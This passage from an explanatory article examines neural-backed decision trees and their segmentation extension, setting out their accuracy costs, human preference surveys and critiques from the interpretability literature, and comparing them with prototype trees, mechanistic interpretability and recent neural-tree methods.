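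A decision between two branches has an entropy of 0.08 bits when the probabilities split 99 to 1, and 1 bit when they split evenly. The team counted a picture as having high path entropy when these values varied widely along its path. In such cases the tree gives one branch nearly all the probability at most steps, but divides it almost evenly at one or two. The ImageNet pictures that ranked highest contained several objects, any of which could plausibly have supplied the label. The pictures with the highest entropy in the ordinary network's output did not look ambiguous in this way.

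Ranking pictures by ordinary entropy puts those for which the network spreads its probability over many classes above those that contain two clear objects. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, while an even spread over all thousand classes has an entropy of about 10 bits. A fairer comparison would be with a method that picks out pictures whose two highest ordinary probabilities are close together and add up to nearly one, which would need no tree. The evidence for path entropy is also a set of example pictures, which can't show how often the method is right.

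Path entropy can also raise false alarms, because each node's score is an average of logits. In the earlier worked example, the tree gave Animal and Vehicle similar probabilities but strongly favored cat over dog. Path entropy flags this pattern, but here the averaging produced it without a second object.

### Tying the decisions to parts of the picture

The seashore pictures show the problem with a label that nobody has tied to anything visible. Wan and colleagues conceded this limitation in *SegNBDT* in June 2020. In that paper, they extended the trees to segmentation, the labelling of every pixel, and also tried to find out what each node responds to.

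Take a node that separates cars from people. It could work by detecting cars and treating everything else as a person, or the other way round. To find out which, the team adapted Grad-CAM, a popular kind of saliency map. Grad-CAM starts from the network's feature maps $A^k$, grids that record how strongly the network detects pattern $k$ at each position. It weights each grid by the average effect of its $N$ positions on the score $\hat{y}$ and keeps the positive part of the sum:

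$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial A^k_{x,y}}$$

The averaging discards position, so in a street scene, two car pixels a thousand pixels apart would have almost the same map. The team's version, Grad-PAM, leaves out the average, so each position keeps its own weight. The team then measures how much each branch's map overlaps with the labelled objects in the picture, and divides by the size of those objects so that large ones, such as roads, don't always score highest. The team takes the branch with the greater overlap to be what the node detects.

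The team also tests which object parts a node relies on. They take pictures in which people have outlined parts such as wheels and headlights, scramble the pixels of one part at a time, and record how much the node's accuracy falls. For the node that separates cars from everything else, scrambling the door lowered accuracy the most in total, but headlights mattered more relative to their size. Windows and wheels, which other vehicles also have, mattered less.

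Scrambling may understate how much a part matters, because it doesn't remove every clue to an object. When the team scrambled every car pixel in its test pictures, the network's accuracy on cars fell from 53.1% to 32.4%, so it still recognized many of them, presumably from their outlines and surroundings. Grad-PAM is also a saliency method. The team had criticized saliency maps for leaving out the decision process, but it uses them here to interpret the tree's decisions. Combining the maps with the tree is still more informative than using either alone, because each map now belongs to one named decision.

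The tree costs more accuracy here than it did in most of the classification tests. These are the results with the largest version of HRNetV2, the segmentation network underneath:

| Pictures | Original network | SegNBDT | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 81.12% | 79.01% | −2.11 |
| Pascal-Context (varied scenes) | 52.54% | 49.12% | −3.42 |
| Look Into Person (people and clothing) | 55.37% | 51.64% | −3.73 |

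Wan and colleagues asked people whether a SegNBDT path with its visual rules or an ordinary Grad-CAM map better explained a pixel's label. Across 429 evaluations, 59.9% favoured SegNBDT, 33.7% favoured Grad-CAM, and the rest chose neither. For wrongly labelled pixels, the split was 80.0% to 12.5%, though only 80 evaluations concerned such pixels.

Of the two groups of respondents, paid online workers without machine-learning training preferred SegNBDT to Grad-CAM by about two to one, while undergraduates in a machine-learning course preferred it by 50% to 35.8%. The students' preference for SegNBDT came entirely from the wrongly labelled pixels. Subtracting the evaluations of those pixels leaves 143 student evaluations of correct labels, of which about 64 favoured Grad-CAM and 58 favoured SegNBDT.

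Like the earlier preference survey, this one measured what people found explanatory, not whether they could catch a mistake. Wan and colleagues warn that explanations can do harm whether the prediction is right or wrong. For example, somebody looking at a dark or low-resolution picture of a car accident might treat a saliency map as evidence of who was to blame.

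## How the idea was received in the interpretability debate

Most published responses discuss the *NBDT* paper rather than the BAIR post. Peter Hase and Owen Shen wrote one of the more detailed responses in 2021, as part of a summary of 70 recent interpretability papers for the Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. They included *NBDT* among six papers on building models that are easier to interpret, and called its accuracy competitive.

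They write that the inner nodes get their meanings through "post-hoc iterative processes". One is the test with unseen classes. In the other, a researcher guesses a node's category, finds pictures whose backbone output is similar to the node's vector, and judges by eye whether they fit. This is somewhat inconsistent, because the method's authors criticized post-hoc explanation.

Hase and Shen call the whole area promising but are "not convinced" that it will influence how people build the highest-performing systems. They point out that models trained on vast amounts of images and text seem to learn many clear concepts anyway, which people can find by inspection. If that holds generally, there is less need to design readable structure into a model. They leave open whether it holds generally and how many of a model's concepts are hard to interpret.

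They also complain that many papers score a model's explanations by how well they match human ones, which measures how convincing the explanations are but not whether they are faithful to the model. The NBDT survey that asked people which of two "experts" to trust has much the same weakness.

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) criticized NBDTs more directly, eight months after the first version of *NBDT*. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, they list NBDTs among the tree methods that rely on post-hoc explanation, because somebody has to work out what the inner nodes mean from the leaf labels. They designed ProtoTree, the bird classifier that Kim and colleagues later tested with people, to avoid this step.

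Each ProtoTree node $n$ stores a vector $p_n$, which describes a small patch of an image in the backbone's own terms. The node looks for the patch of the new picture whose vector $\tilde{z}$ is nearest to $p_n$, and treats the stored pattern as present with probability

$$p = e^{-\lVert \tilde{z} - p_n \rVert}$$

After training, Nauta and colleagues replace each stored vector with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image. A node can then show part of a real photograph, whereas an NBDT node has only a word. The pruned tree for 200 bird species has about 200 patches, and a typical path through it has about eight decisions.

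This solves only part of the problem, because the backbone still determines what counts as similar. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear why the model matched a picture to a patch, and that patches near the root are sometimes less meaningful than those near the leaves. But readers can spot a bad rule from a displayed patch, such as the green leaf that one node uses to separate gray catbirds from black terns. They could not have discovered an NBDT's reliance on blue backgrounds by reading its labels.

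### How much of the model can a person read?

Rudin's main argument against post-hoc explanation is that a second model can't be completely faithful to the black box it explains. If it were, nobody would need the black box. If it matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't rely on any particular explanation. Even a model that agrees closely with the black box may reach the same answers from different information. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so such a model could fit well even if COMPAS never used race.

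An experiment summarized by Hase and Shen shows that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still badly mislead people about how the model works. Researchers built a bail model that relied on race and gender, features that law students had called unacceptable. Of the students shown the model's real rules, 9.1% were willing to deploy it. Another group saw substitute rules that agreed with the model on more than 97% of cases but avoided race and gender and used features the students approved of. In that group, 88% were willing to deploy the model.

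An NBDT with hard inference has an advantage over a separate tree fitted to a network's outputs. The separate tree can produce the same outputs as the network for the wrong reasons. The NBDT avoids this problem for the last stage of the computation because there is no second model.

For images, Rudin has a more ambitious goal, based on how experts explain classifications to each other, often by pointing to parts of the picture and saying why they matter. Her example is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. ProtoTree builds on this design. An NBDT path doesn't identify any part of the picture.

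On the other hand, she rejects any single definition of interpretability and describes a spectrum, from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. An NBDT would probably fall towards the lightly constrained end. Whether it counts as interpretable would matter under a rule she proposes for certain high-stakes decisions, which would forbid black boxes whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. If a regulator accepted NBDTs as interpretable, a company could comply by adding a tree to the last layer of its network and leaving the rest as opaque as before.

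In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton defines two terms that describe the disagreement more precisely. He calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He writes that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

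Someone who has the ten logits for a CIFAR-10 picture could work through an NBDT by hand in a few minutes, using only averages and comparisons. ImageNet is much harder, because the first decision alone compares two averages that together cover all thousand logits. Nobody could do either by hand starting from the pixels. Nauta and colleagues report that ProtoTree, a model of the same general type, has about 24 million trainable parameters. The stored patches and the leaves account for roughly half a percent of these, and nearly all the rest are in the backbone.

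Whether an NBDT is decomposable depends on what counts as a node's input. Lipton requires a decomposable model's inputs to be interpretable, which rules out models built on anonymous features, and the numbers an NBDT's backbone produces are anonymous. But each node score is also an average of logits, and a logit has a plain meaning, such as the score for cat or for truck. "The animals' average score was higher than the vehicles'" is therefore an accurate and intuitive, though limited, account of a decision.

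Li and colleagues view neural decision trees in general more favorably. They consider these trees interpretable by design because each node has a distinct function. They think networks that use a class hierarchy but have no decision branches contribute little to interpretability. The distinction can be slight for NBDTs, since the same retrained weights perform about equally well on CIFAR-100 with or without the branches.

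Node names also aren't necessarily worthless just because people find them afterwards. Lipton notes that post-hoc explanations can be informative without revealing how a model works, and that people's explanations of their own decisions may be like this. He also suggests that to contest a decision, people need clear reasoning based on claims that could turn out false, and some way to change the decision if they do. An NBDT path partly meets this standard. A user can dispute the step that sent a dog to the Vehicle branch, but has no obvious way to correct it without retraining the network.

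### Paths that are longer than the reason

There is also a logical objection to treating the path through a decision tree as an explanation. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, define an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and from which nothing can be dropped. They then show that a path can be much longer than this. Take four yes-or-no features and the rule

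$$f = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)$$

which gives 1 if the first two features are both 1, or if the last two are. A tree that tests the features in order needs all four tests to classify the example (1, 0, 1, 1). But the last two values settle the answer whatever the first two are. With $n$ features paired in the same way, a path can contain $n$ tests when the reason contains two. This isn't the result of a badly built tree, since removing any node would make it less accurate.

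Decision trees often contain paths with unnecessary tests. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), Izza and colleagues found such paths in textbook examples and even in trees that are provably optimal for their size. In some of the trees they trained with standard tools, these paths covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs. They worry that unnecessary conditions in a medical explanation could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. Their algorithms remove these conditions in negligible time.

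Both papers deal with trees that test one feature at each node, so the results don't apply directly to NBDTs. NBDTs with hard inference seem to avoid this problem. In the example above, the answer 1 appears at three different leaves, so a different decision can still lead to the same answer. An NBDT has exactly one leaf for each class, so changing any decision on the path changes the prediction. No decision follows from the others. In the four-class example from earlier, raising the logits for truck and ship by the same amount can change a decision from Animal to Vehicle without affecting the choice between cat and dog.

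An NBDT's explanations are too long within each node, because every node weighs all the features that the backbone computes. Hada and colleagues use sparse trees, so they can inspect the few features that a node uses, then alter those features in the network to change its classification in a chosen way. This is better evidence of what a node does than a label is, because it involves predicting the effect of an intervention.

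### What a label can show

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues more generally that interpretability is about connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, which labels alone don't do. Its example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret, but the mathematics would be the same if random strings replaced all the names. According to the post, checking whether a node labeled "tree" really represents trees is as hard as checking whether a neuron does.

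The post doesn't discuss NBDTs, but its argument fits them well because the WordNet names have no effect on the calculation. The argument is weaker for the leaves, because thousands of labeled test pictures connect the "cat" leaf to cats, and the accuracy figures measure how good the connection is. The inner nodes have some of this support too, since training rewards the model for sending every cat and dog down the Animal branch. But the pictures only support reading a node's label as a list of the classes below it. The word "Animal" covers more, including elephants, and the tests on unseen classes only moderately supported this broader meaning. Replacing each label with its list would be more accurate, but on ImageNet the lists near the root would have hundreds of entries.

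A commenter agrees with the post's main point but thinks its title goes too far. If one model solves a problem with five unlabeled parameters and another needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the smaller one more interpretable. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. This argument applies to a small tree that replaces a network, but it gives NBDTs little support, because their tree sits on top of the backbone and leaves the number of unlabeled parameters about the same.

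### Neural trees in 2025 and 2026

Hase and Shen's doubt about the area's influence looks justified so far, since recent work on neural trees mostly concerns tabular data and fairly small image networks rather than the most capable systems.

The main alternative to interpretability by design is mechanistic interpretability, which means working out the computations inside already trained networks. Chris Olah, who created the interpretability journal Distill, is a prominent optimist about this approach. In a 2019 account that Hase and Shen summarize, he expects good interpretability to be possible even for very large models, because he thinks concepts will be expressed more clearly in larger models. He also hopes it could be used to check models for problems before deployment. Rudin, by contrast, would avoid opaque models wherever the stakes are high.

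The two approaches now overlap somewhat. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the extraction of readable rules from image networks alongside circuits (groups of connected units that perform a task together) and sparse features (patterns of activity of which only a few occur at once). One of its examples, NeSyFOLD, runs all the training images through a trained network and records the activity of the filters in the last convolutional layer as a table of ones and zeros. A learning algorithm turns this table into if-then rules, which then serve as the classifier.

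NeSyFOLD reads filters that respond to local visual patterns, at an earlier point in the network than the final class scores an NBDT uses. An automatic labeling algorithm attaches words to the filters, so checking the labels is still a problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* also warns that people's understanding falls sharply as the number of rules grows. One remedy is to train the network so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class.

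Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also try to connect trees to the image. The extended version of their paper adds a tree of receptive field maps, which show the areas of the image that can influence a given feature.

Other researchers turn trees into networks. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) starts with a large collection of partly random decision trees and makes each branch a hidden neuron. One set of weights records which features the branch uses, and another records the mix of classes at its end. Further training can adjust these weights. The paper calls the resulting network interpretable by construction, but the network combines the outputs of many trees, and Wan and colleagues wrote in *SegNBDT* that doing this loses interpretability.

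Neural trees have also become tools for post-hoc explanation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use them to explain single predictions of black-box models on tabular data, the usual form of data in finance and healthcare. They build on LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a black box's behavior around one example. Their version makes many slightly altered copies $x_i$ of the example $x$, records the black box's outputs $f(x_i)$, and fits an ordinary decision tree to them. It then converts the tree into a small neural network $g$ with smooth splits and trains it to reduce

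$$\sum_i \pi(x_i, x)\,\lVert f(x_i) - g(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where the weight $\pi$ is larger for copies closer to the original. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report that these trees match the black box more closely than the linear models and ordinary trees that people usually use with LIME, at a higher computing cost.

In this work, the neural tree is the kind of second model Rudin warns about, one built to explain a black box. The fidelity score measures how closely the tree's outputs match the black box's on altered copies of the inputs, but a close match doesn't show that the two models use the same features.
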